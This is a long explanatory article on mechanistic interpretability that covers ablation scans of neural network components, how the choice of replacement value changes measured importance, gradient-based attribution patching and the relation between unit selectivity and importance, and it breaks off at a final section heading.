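# Identifying What Neural Network Components Do by Systematic Ablation and Substitution

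## What a component scan measures

In a component scan, an experimenter disables or replaces one part of a trained neural network, measures how much the network's performance on a task changes, restores the part, and repeats the process for each of the other parts. Researchers then use the resulting table of effects to try to work out what the parts do. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a network's inner computations in order to translate them into algorithms that people can understand. A scan intervenes on the network, while some other methods in the field only observe it.

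Long before artificial neural networks existed, neuroscientists inferred what a brain region does from what a person or animal can no longer do without it. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare neuroscience with research on artificial networks, mention natural brain damage in people, lesions that experimenters make in animals, and temporary methods such as transcranial magnetic stimulation, which disturbs a patch of cortex from outside the skull. Geneticists inactivate one gene and look at how the organism differs, which they call a knockout. Some interpretability researchers have borrowed the term, and *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it as a synonym for removing part of a network. Biologists have since adopted deep mutational scanning, which measures the effects of thousands of mutations of a gene or protein in one experiment.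 People who work on artificial networks have a large advantage over biologists because they can undo the damage exactly and run the same inputs again.

### The parts of a transformer

Most recent scans are of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A language model receives text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Each position in the row has a vector, a long list of numbers, which at the start encodes little more than the token at that position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the computation as a series of additions to these vectors. The running total is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice, first from an attention block and then from a feedforward block, which many researchers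 call an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a web publication on the inner workings of transformers, says that blocks "read" from the stream and "write" to it. Reading means multiplying the stream by a matrix, and writing means adding a vector to it.

An attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For the current position, a head computes a set of attention weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Heads are therefore the parts that move information from one position in the text to another. An MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear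 function are the activations of the block's neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. The entries of the matrices in both kinds of block are the model's weights. They are set by training and stay the same from input to input, while the activations change.

At the end, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. Since that vector is a sum, each score is also a sum (ignoring some rescaling along the way), with one term for each head and each MLP block. Removing a head removes its term, but it also changes the stream that every later block reads, and so changes those blocks' terms too. An ordinary scan lets these later changes happen and measures the total effect.

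### One component at a time

A component is any part of the network that the experimenter intervenes on as a unit, such as a neuron, an attention head, a whole block, or one or more weights. The experimenter has to choose the unit, because the network's computation may not divide along the same lines as its architecture.

1. List the components, for example all the attention heads.
2. Choose an intervention. Substitution replaces a component's output or weights with some alternative. Ablation is the kind of substitution meant to remove the information a component carries: the experimenter sets its output to a value that does not depend on the current input, such as zero or an average, or takes the output from another input. (Which of these one picks can change the result a good deal.)
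3. Choose the inputs, sorted by task, and a measure of performance, such as accuracy.
4. Run the intact network on all the inputs and record the measure for each task.
5. Alter one component, run the same inputs, record the measure again, and restore the component. Repeat for the rest of the list.

The effect of component *c* on task *t* is a subtraction:

E(c, t) = M_t(intact network) − M_t(network with c altered)

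where M_t is the measure on task *t*. If higher scores are better, a positive effect means harm. With an error rate the subtraction runs the other way, so that harm still comes out positive. When the alteration is an ablation, the size of the effect on a given measure is the component's importance for that task. The list of a component's effects across all the tasks, inputs or measures is its effect profile.

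*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) scans the 192 attention heads in layers 24 to 29 of Gemma 4 31B, a Google language model. The researchers froze those layers and trained a small linear interface around them for each task. They then zeroed each head in turn and recorded the rise in error, counting a head as critical for a task if the error rose by more than 0.03. This cut-off is a convention, since the increases in error taper off gradually.

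Scanning only part of the model also reduces the computation required. A scan of N components needs N + 1 runs over the whole set of inputs. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 heads and about 37,000 MLP neurons, so with 1,000 prompts, scanning the heads takes 145,000 passes through the network and scanning the neurons takes about 37 million. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that exhaustive head scans have tended to use small models such as GPT-2 for this reason, and that the findings may not carry over to much larger ones.

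### Reading the table

Suppose an experimenter tests a network with three components, A, B and C, on three tasks with 100 prompts each. In the invented results below, the first row gives the intact network's accuracy in per cent, and each of the other rows gives the drop, in percentage points, after ablating one component.

| | Task 1: add two numbers | Task 2: repeat a name from earlier in the text | Task 3: give a word's opposite |
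|---|---|---|---|
| Intact accuracy | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Drop without A | 40 | 38 | 37 |
| Drop without B | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Drop without C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers in these rows are not enough to conclude that A is needed for everything, that B is needed for task 2, or that C is not needed, though these are natural readings.

A may supply something that all three tasks use. Alternatively, replacing A's output with zero may give the later layers a stream unlike anything they received in training, which would cause them to make errors on almost any task. The profile looks the same in either case. B might matter just as much for fifty other tasks that nobody tried, since three tasks are a tiny sample of what a language model can do. Another component may do the same work as C and keep the score up when C is removed.

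The measure may also be too coarse to detect what C does. Suppose ablating C lowers the probability of the right token from 0.9 to 0.6 on each of the 90 prompts in task 1 that the intact network gets right, and changes nothing on the other 10. The right token is still the most probable on those 90, so accuracy does not change and the measured effect is 0. If the experimenter measured the log of that probability instead, the effect would be ln 0.9 − ln 0.6, or about 0.41, on each of the 90. The choice of measure also matters in practice. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, citing 2019 work by Michel and colleagues, reports that different measures can rank the importance of the same heads in contradictory ways, and that the ranking also changes between datasets and tasks.

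### Four claims about a component

Someone who looks at the table may conclude that "B handles names". That sentence can mean at least four things, and papers often slide from one to another:

- B matters for task 2, given this intervention, these inputs and this measure.
- B matters more for task 2 than for other tasks.
- B's output carries information about which name came earlier.
- B copies the earlier name into the prediction.

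The table directly supports the statement that B matters for task 2, but only under the conditions of the test. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads that emerge when developers train a language model further for reasoning, sets groups of heads to zero and takes a large drop only as evidence that the network needs the group when removal is complete. This caution is sensible because whether a component appears necessary can depend on how it is disabled. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a song region disrupts singing at once, while a permanent lesion causes a deficit from which the bird recovers.

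Saying that B matters *more* for names means comparing cells within a row. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* uses such a comparison to define a task-specific head. Removing the head must cause a substantial drop on one task and very little on unrelated ones. B would meet this definition, but A would not. The comparison assumes that a point of accuracy means the same thing on every task, which is doubtful. Guessing scores 50 on a yes-or-no task, so a network that starts at 90 has only about 40 points to lose. Neuroscientists prefer to see two components with opposite patterns of damage, called a double dissociation, before they speak of separate functions.

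Whether B carries information about the name is a different question, which researchers usually study by observation. They train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some property of the input from a component's activations. If the probe can tell from B's output which name occurred, the information is there. But as Ferrando and colleagues stress, an accurate probe shows a correlation and gives no evidence that the model uses the information. They quote a line from neuroscience: "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation". A component can also matter without carrying information. One that adds the same vector to the stream for every input carries no information about the input, yet setting its output to zero could do a lot of harm if later layers rely on that constant.

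Swapping activations between inputs gives more direct evidence of what information the network uses. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a model completes "Rome is in" with "Italy". The experimenter takes the output of one MLP block from a run on "Paris is in" and inserts it into the Rome run, and the prediction changes to "France". So the block's output carried something that distinguishes the two cities, and the later computation depended on it. The experiment doesn't show what the block did to produce that output.

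The remaining claim, that B copies the name, is about an operation. The 35-point drop is little help in testing it, because several operations would produce the same drop. B might copy the name, lower the scores of the other names in the text so that the right one wins, or mark the name's position so that a head in a later layer can find and copy it. To choose between these, the experimenter needs tests for which they predict different results. One test is to replace B's output with its output from a prompt that is identical except that it has "Maria" in place of "Anna". If B copies, the answer should shift towards Maria. If B marks a position or lowers the scores of the other names, the answer should stay with Anna, since neither the position nor the other names have changed. A prompt with only one name then helps to separate those two operations. If B works by lowering the scores of other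 names, ablating it there should do little harm, because there are no other names.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* distinguishes causal relevance, which an ablation can establish, from causal role, and asks researchers to state the operation they have in mind and derive predictions from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a formal version, in which a description such as "this head implements copying" is correct if intervening on the description has the same consequences as intervening on the network. The claim about an operation is the strongest of the four because it implies the most predictions, including predictions about untested prompts and interventions, and the failure of any of them can prove it wrong.

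### Role as contribution to a capacity

A component's role is what it contributes to the network's computation, stated so that it yields predictions of this kind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends that a description of a role cover both what makes the component active and what follows when it is, and treats the description as a candidate until someone has validated it. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) is a classic philosophical statement of the idea that a role is a contribution to something larger. On its account, a part of a system has the function of doing φ, relative to an analysis of how the system can do ψ, if the part can do φ within that system and the analysis is a good one that relies on the part's doing φ. For example, the heart's function is to pump because its pumping appears in the explanation of how the circulatory system transports food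 and oxygen.

Cummins's plainest example is an assembly line. The workers' tasks, and the order in which they are done, explain how the line can make its product. Each worker can do many things, but his function is the one that appears in that explanation. If the line makes several products, the same skill may matter for one and be irrelevant to another. Something similar may hold in networks, and He and colleagues warn that a component's role may change across tasks and contexts.

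Ablating a component is like sending one worker home from an assembly line and checking whether the product still appears. The line would also stop if someone cut the electricity, even though the power cable assembles nothing. So a part can be necessary without having the function that its removal seems to reveal. Cummins gives an example of a part that has a function but isn't necessary. His left kidney has the function of removing waste from his blood, although his right kidney could normally do this alone. In a scan, the left kidney would look like component C, because removing it would normally make little difference.

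Critics think Cummins's account assigns functions too freely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* describes a bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. The dirt helps explain how the pipe controls the flow, so it seems to acquire a function. Cummins accepts that functions are relative to the capacity one wants to explain, which is arguably convenient for trained networks. *Borrowed Geometry* tests heads from a language model on tasks unrelated to language, and a head could have a function there even though nobody trained it for that purpose.

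He does add a restriction, though, that applies to claims about scans. An analysis is worth having to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity of the whole and different in kind from it, so that the organisation of the parts explains much of what the whole can do. "B's function is to get names right" fails on both counts, since it assigns the network's ability to one head. "B copies the token that another head has located" is the right sort of claim, but a row of accuracy drops isn't enough to support it.

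## Choosing what replaces the component

To disable a component, an experimenter has to replace its output with some value, because the later layers require an input. Five choices are common. In the table, a(x) is the component's output on input x, X′ is another input drawn at random from the same task, and E is an average over inputs.

| Replacement | Value used instead of a(x) | Question |
|---|---|---|
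| Zero ablation | 0 | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | μ = E[a(X′)], the average over a reference set of inputs | How much does performance depend on the way the output varies within that set? |
| Resample ablation | a(X′) | What happens if the component carries information about the wrong input? |
| Counterfactual ablation | a(π(x)), where π(x) is a copy of x with one relevant detail changed | Does the effect of that detail pass through this component? |
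| Optimal ablation | a_opt, the constant a that minimises E[L(network with a inserted, intact network)] | How well could the network do if the component carried no information about the input? |

L is a loss, which measures how far the altered network's predictions are from the intact network's.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that this value is arbitrary to the model, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. *Thinking Sparks!* writes the output as a(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is the average and δ(x) is a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, including any constant that later layers rely on, while mean ablation removes only δ. Because μ is averaged over a reference set, the result of mean ablation depends on which inputs that set contains. If it contains only questions about French cities,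 whatever the component does for all such questions is part of μ and is not removed.

Counterfactual ablation is the swap from the Rome and Paris example. Most researchers call it activation patching, though some use that name for any replacement of activations. A popular test case is indirect object identification, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the network should complete with "Mary". To make the matched input, the experimenter changes only the names, so the other tokens stay in place. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the usual argument for counterfactual ablation, which is that the component only takes values it would produce on a real input. It adds that the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task. If the new name is random, for example, the experiment measures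 how the network prefers "Mary" to a random name, rather than how it comes to produce "Mary" at all.

### One neuron, several effects

Suppose a neuron has activations of 4, 4, 4 and 8 on four equally common inputs. Suppose also that the later layers pass this number unchanged to the output, and that the experimenter measures damage as the squared difference between the intact and altered outputs.

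- Zero ablation: the differences are 4, 4, 4 and 8, so the average damage is (16 + 16 + 16 + 64) / 4 = 28.
- Mean ablation: the mean is 5 and the differences are 1, 1, 1 and 3, so the average damage is (1 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 3.
- Resample ablation: with probability 3/8 the draw puts a 4 in place of the 8 or the 8 in place of a 4, which costs 16. Otherwise it costs nothing. The average damage is 6.

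In this simple setting, the damage from zero ablation always equals the square of the mean plus the variance (25 + 3 for the first neuron). Mean ablation does damage equal to the variance, and resampling does twice that. A second neuron, with activations of −3, −3, 3 and 3, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 9, so zero and mean ablation both do damage of 9. The first neuron therefore looks about three times as important as the second under zero ablation, but only a third as important under mean ablation.

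The mean is also the optimal constant here, but only because the later layers are so simple and the damage is a squared difference. If the later layers instead took the absolute value of the second neuron's activation, which is always 3 or −3, the intact output would be 3 on every input. Inserting the mean would then cause damage of 9, while inserting 3 or resampling would cause none. Because the output would not depend on the activation's sign, all the damage from mean ablation would come from inserting 0, a value that the neuron never takes.

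Real networks show the same dependence on the mean. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the top 1 per cent of units for each grammatical phenomenon it tested, replaced their activations with zero and then with the mean, and correlated the two sets of accuracy drops. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models, including Llama and Mistral, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Mean activations in the five models are within about a ten-thousandth of zero, so the two interventions are almost the same. GPT-2's means are often well away from zero. Much ablation research uses GPT-2, so agreement or disagreement between the two interventions in that model may not carry over to newer ones.

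### Lost information and misleading information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, say a replacement can do damage by deleting information about the input that later layers would have used, or by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a head carries the name "Mary". If the experimenter only deletes the name, the network has to guess. If the experimenter instead replaces the head's output with one from a prompt about Anna, the network may confidently answer "Anna", or later layers may receive one name from this head and another from the rest of the network, a combination that never occurred in training.

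Li and Janson define a component's importance by asking what the best performance is that the network could have achieved without it. The replacement must then be independent of the input. Zero, mean and resample ablation meet this condition, but counterfactual ablation doesn't quite, because π(x) shares most of its content with x. The first three methods all delete the component's information about the input. So if one of them does more damage than another, the excess must come from spoofing, and the method that does the least damage comes closest to measuring deletion alone. This method always inserts a constant, since a random replacement does at least as much damage, on average, as the best single value. No formula gives the constant, so Li and Janson find it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

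They compared the methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, ablating one attention head or MLP block at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation. By their reasoning, spoofing therefore accounts for nearly nine tenths of the damage that zero ablation measures on a typical component. Optimal ablation also came closest to counterfactual ablation in how it ranked the components, with a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. These correlations are better evidence for optimal ablation than its low damage, which follows from its definition.

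Li and Janson also offer an argument from circuits. Earlier researchers had worked out by hand which connections in GPT-2 small carry out the task. Li and Janson compared this circuit with ones found by automated search, measuring the damage from ablating everything outside each circuit. With optimal constants, the damage was 29 per cent lower for the best circuit of the same size than for the handmade one. With the other ablation methods, it was 84 to 85 per cent lower, even though the circuits found were smaller. If the handmade circuit is roughly right, much of the damage measured for it with the other methods comes from something other than missing parts.

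However, training fits the optimal constant to one task. Every prompt in this test calls for a name, so a head that signals "a name comes next" gives the same signal each time. A constant can supply that signal, so the head's measured importance is near zero. The mean over the task's own prompts has the same drawback. Zero ablation would detect such a head, but its measurement would also include a good deal of spoofing. Optimal ablation is a good way to answer Li and Janson's question, but finding everything a component contributes is a different question.

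### Later comparisons

Mueller and colleagues tested three replacements for finding circuits. They scored each circuit by how far its behaviour departs from the whole network's, where 0 is a perfect match. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the same search method scored 0.03 with counterfactual ablation, 0.29 with the mean and 0.30 with optimal constants, while random circuits scored 0.75. In a small Qwen model, the three replacements scored similarly, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16. These results don't refute Li and Janson, because the evaluation itself used counterfactual ablation, which favours circuits found in the same way, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. They also learned the optimal constants separately from the circuit to save computation, whereas Li and Janson learn the two together.

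Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, added another constant, the value that a neuron takes most often. They ablated random sets of neurons inside attention blocks to find the least harmful method. Before ablation, the language model Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60 per cent of the time. With half of these neurons ablated, its accuracy was 51 per cent with the most common value, 50 with the mean, 48 with zero and between 18 and 27 with resampling. The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens and generated text, which are further from normal input than another prompt of the same task would be. The best replacement varied between models. In an image model, the three constants did equally well within the margin of error. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, values from random tokens gave the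 lowest loss once 90 per cent of the neurons were ablated.

When researchers ablate a few strongly involved components, the choice has often made little difference:

- *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* removed five heads that matter for school mathematics problems from Llama-3.1-8B. The score fell by 40.6 points with zero and 36.3 with the mean, and general performance fell by 1.0 point with either.
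- *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave a model worked sums whose answers were all one too high, a pattern that the model normally continues. Ablating one set of heads made it return to ordinary addition in every case, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or the heads' output on a matched ordinary sum.
- *Beyond Importance* (2026) found the same most important group of components for recalling facts in GPT-2 small, the first MLP block, with zero, the mean and values from another prompt.

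The size of an effect is less stable across replacement methods. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the 0.1 per cent of neurons that contributed most to each of several domains in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. In three of the domains, mean ablation lowered accuracy on the domain's own tasks by 6.2, 8.0 and 1.8 points, and zero ablation lowered it by 8.5, 6.2 and 3.7 points. Zero ablation therefore had a larger effect in the first and third domains but a smaller one in the second. Accuracy on tasks outside the domain fell by less than a point each time, so both methods support the conclusion that the damage is concentrated in the domain.

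The choice seems to matter most when an experimenter keeps a small set of components and ablates all the others, which is the usual test of a circuit. Any misleading values then come from nearly the whole network. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that this test gives more variable results with zero ablation than with mean ablation, and notes that zeroing the other heads can produce a high score by removing interference. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Miller and colleagues that such scores can change substantially with the ablation method, and therefore reports results for several replacements.

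### Where to intervene, and what to compare with

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows that an experimenter can also insert the right value in the wrong place. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 attention blocks joins the outputs of its 12 heads, 64 numbers each, into a vector of 768 numbers, then multiplies it by a matrix called the output projection. Zeroing a head's 64 numbers before the multiplication removes exactly that head's contribution. After the multiplication, every number mixes contributions from all 12 heads, so zeroing 64 of them removes part of the whole block's output and leaves most of the intended head's contribution in place. Huang found this error in existing code.

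Huang scanned all 144 heads both ways on a copying task to see how much this matters. Each prompt has four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the network should supply the fourth. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads didn't overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again didn't overlap. Some recent papers intervene in the right place. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) zeroes heads before the projection, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) inserts their means there. If a paper doesn't say where it intervenes, a reader would have to check its code.

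The rest of Huang's experiment uses the correct version and concerns which conclusions an effect can support. GPT-2 small gets 99.5 per cent of the copying prompts right and none of a set of simple additions. An ablation can't lower accuracy on the additions because it is already zero. On copying, where accuracy is near its ceiling, the model can lose confidence with little or no change in accuracy, as with component C in the invented table. Huang therefore measured the log probability of the right answer, which averages −0.83 on copying and −7.44 on addition and can rise or fall on both.

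Huang used 100 copying prompts to select the five heads with the largest effects and another 100 to test them. Three of the five are in the first layer, one is in the second and one is in the last. On the new prompts, ablating one of them lowered the log probability by 0.412 on average. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose effects averaged 0.029, and 1,000 random sets matched by layer, whose effects averaged 0.051. None of the sets reached 0.412, which gives p = 0.001 for each comparison. The test rules out luck as the reason the five heads ranked highest, but it is easier to pass than the p-values suggest. The order of the 144 heads was almost identical on the two halves of the data (a rank correlation of 0.974), so the top five from one half were nearly certain to beat random sets on the other.

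This doesn't show that the heads matter for copying in particular. To test that, Huang subtracted each head set's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 for the five heads and averaged 0.011 for random sets, but about 8 per cent of the random sets had a difference at least as large as the five heads did (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to reporting the outcome. The difference shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, the same test gave a clear difference of 0.492 (p = 0.001). Addition is an awkward control for both models because neither can do it. A fall in the log probability of an answer the network was never going to give is hard to interpret as damage to an ability. A second task that the network performs well would make a better comparison.

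Huang ranks causal claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability (a probe can read the information), intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. The evidence for the five heads in GPT-2 small reaches the level of an intervention effect. To move from a specific contribution to a mechanistic role, Huang would want further evidence, such as activation patching or tests of how the effect depends on the input. Even the intervention effect is uncertain, because Huang used only zero ablation and acknowledges that part of the damage may come from an activation that never occurred in training. Repeating the scan with means or resampled values would help settle whether it does, especially for the three heads in the first layer, because every later layer receives their output.

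### When zero and mean ablation disagree

In *Thinking Sparks!*, the choice of replacement seemed to determine whether there was a finding at all. The paper compares groups of heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained for reasoning. One group emerged with that training, and another appeared only in the circuits of the model before that training. In a pilot on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, replacing five heads from either group with their means lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. The researchers concluded that mean ablation separated the groups too weakly, so they used zero ablation for the main experiments. They explain that a good reference set is hard to build for open-ended mathematics because prompts differ in length, content and stage of reasoning.

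With zero ablation, the scores on the same competition were:

| Heads set to zero | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 66.2 |
| Heads that emerged with reasoning training | 59.0 |
| Heads found only before that training | 53.0 |
| Heads from circuits for TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz | 0.0 |

The sharp separation comes from the TriviaQA heads, which the pilot that used mean ablation, as reported, didn't include. Between the two groups it included, zero ablation gives a gap of six points, with the older heads mattering more than the reasoning heads. The order reverses on AIME, a harder competition, but the gap in the 2024 edition is only 3.4 points, or about one problem out of thirty. The evidence that the two methods disagree is therefore weak.

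Clearer separation between groups is not a good reason to prefer zero ablation, because a more damaging replacement can produce more differences, some of which may come from spoofing. The TriviaQA heads resemble component A in the invented table. Zeroing them reduced the score to 0 on all four benchmarks, either because every task needs what they do or because later layers depend on a constant that they supply. Replacing their outputs with the mean outputs would help distinguish these explanations, because it restores the constant. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, zeroing the corresponding heads lowered the competition score only from 81.9 to 79.5 and raised the 2024 AIME score from 40.0 to 50.0.

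So zero ablation supports the claim that the smaller model fails without its TriviaQA heads, and the pilot gives no reason to doubt this. Neither experiment is good evidence that the heads that emerged with training are specialised for reasoning. Two interventions can also give different results without either being wrong, as *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) argues for activation patching and weight ablation. When a network stores the same information in several places, patching one copy may change the network's answer even though removing that copy does no harm.

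### Gradients as a fast scan

All these interventions require at least one run of the network per component. Attribution patching replaces the runs with an estimate from calculus. Let M be the measure of performance as a function of one component's activation, a the normal activation, and δ the replacement minus a. The true change is M(a + δ) − M(a). The estimate is

∇M(a) · δ

which is the slope of M at the normal activation multiplied by the size of the change. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the slope for every component at once. With counterfactual replacements, an experimenter needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt. The scan of GPT-2's MLP neurons on 1,000 prompts, which would take about 37 million passes with real interventions, takes about 3,000.

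The same approximation works for zero and mean ablation, and again shows how they differ. If g is the slope and a is the activation, treated as a single number, the estimated harm from zeroing, averaged over inputs, is E[g·a], which equals E[g]·E[a] plus the covariance of g and a. For mean ablation, only the covariance remains. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) measured both terms for features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a sum of many rarely active parts. The covariance was the larger term in 52 per cent of the estimates for GPT-2 and 17 per cent of those for Llama-3.1-8B, though the Llama figure rests on 23 estimates.

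A slope describes the effect of small changes, but replacing a component may be a large change. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared slope-based estimates with the results of real patching and found that the two were weakly related (R² = 0.27) and that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. The paper's title refers to the method's success in recovering known circuits, for which a rough ranking can be enough.

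Estimates can also be far too small. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two positions, and the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is the difference between their scores. At s = 6 the weight is 0.998. If a replacement changes s to −6, the weight drops to 0.002, a fall of 0.995. But the curve is almost flat at s = 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the estimated fall for this change of 12 in s is only 12 × 0.0025, or 0.03. The scan would miss this head even though its attention has moved almost entirely to the other position. *AtP* (2024) documents many such misses and reduces them by computing the attention weights exactly and using the slope only for the rest of the network. How often this matters depends on the intervention. In experiments that swapped a whole residual-stream state, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that 90 per cent of the effect remained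 when the attention weights stayed fixed.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the layers after the component. By Taylor's theorem, the error is ½ δᵀHδ plus a smaller remainder, where H, the Hessian, describes how the slope changes. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function and was almost uncorrelated with it (0.04), so corrections based on the component alone made the estimates worse. Zhang and Wang instead compute ½ δᵀHδ for the whole network directly, which takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass. They divide the size of this term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. If the score is near 1 or above, the error may be as large as the estimate.

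In the attention example, the score is about 6, which is a clear warning sign. Adding the correction raises the estimate only from 0.03 to 0.21, because the remainder is large when δ is large. To fix this, Zhang and Wang split the change into several steps and correct each one. Five steps give 0.991, close to the true value of 0.995. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent.

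Mueller and colleagues also found that averaging slopes over several points between the two activations, a method called integrated gradients, generally gave the best circuits. It even beat exact patching of single connections in some cases, although they ran the exact method on fewer examples because of its cost. (Different gradient methods can still disagree about which components belong in a circuit.)

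Researchers often use the gradients to shortlist components and then run real interventions on them. This catches overestimates but misses any component whose estimate was too small to reach the shortlist, so a reliability score has to cover the low end of the ranking as well as the top.

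## What a unit responds to and how much it matters

Researchers can measure a unit's selectivity without ablating anything, by recording its activations on many inputs. Selectivity is how strongly a unit's activity differs between kinds of input. For example, a neuron in an image classifier is highly selective if it is active on pictures of cats and almost inactive otherwise. The recordings don't establish whether the network uses the neuron to recognise cats, or whether it would do badly on cats without it. A unit's importance, the harm done by ablating it, also depends on what the later layers do with its activation and on what else they receive.

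Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a measure of selectivity from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation on all other classes. If activations are never negative, the result ranges from 0, when the average is the same for every class, to 1, when only one class activates the unit.

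Suppose a classifier sorts images into cats, dogs, cars and ships, with equal numbers of each. The table gives invented results for four of its units, with drops in percentage points.

| Unit | Average activation on cats | Average on other classes | Selectivity | Drop on cats | Drop on each other class | Overall drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 1 | 0.8 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Q | 9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
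| R | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| S | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Units P and Q have identical recorded activations, but only removing P harms the network's performance. The later layers may multiply Q's activation by weights close to zero, or another unit may supply the same information. Unit R is barely selective, yet removing it harms performance on every class, as one would expect if it detects outlines. Only an intervention could distinguish R from S.

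The index ignores scale, so a unit with average activations of 0.009 and 0.001 also scores 0.8. It can also understate how well a unit separates groups of classes. A unit whose activation is 5 on every cat and dog and 0 on every car and ship separates animals from vehicles perfectly, but its index is only 0.5 because μ_rest is 5/3.

### Selectivity and average damage

Morcos and colleagues asked whether selective units tend to be the important ones in real networks. They used a small network that reads handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer network that recognises ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and a 50-layer network for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The two larger networks are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a map of activations, which the researchers treated as one unit. They set units to zero one at a time and measured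 the change in loss on test images.

For the digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective units did no more harm than ablating others. Morcos and Barrett's (2018) blog post, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, describes the result as showing that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons with no obvious preference. The paper warns that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

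Depth probably accounts for some of the negative correlation. Selectivity rises from layer to layer, and ablations did more harm in early layers, so pooling the layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and harm were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues analyzed each layer of the CIFAR-10 network separately, they found the negative correlation mainly in the early layers and no correlation in the later ones.

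They chose zero as the replacement because mean ablation did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks, the reverse of what Li and Janson found in GPT-2. One possible reason is that these networks set every negative activation to zero, so zero is a common value for a unit, while its mean may be a value it rarely takes.

How much a typical unit matters also depends on whether the network has memorised its training data. Morcos and colleagues shuffled some or all of the training labels, so that a network could get the affected images right only by memorising them. They then ablated more and more units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images. Networks that had memorised lost accuracy sooner. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising uses more of the network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to be in use. Dropout, which switches off random units during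 training, protected the memorising networks only up to about the fraction of units it had switched off.

The pattern also appeared without shuffled labels. Of 200 networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10, the five that generalised best were more robust to ablation than the five that generalised worst. Across 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. A drop in accuracy that is typical after an ablation in one network can therefore be exceptional in another, so raw drops are hard to compare between networks.

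### One class in a thousand

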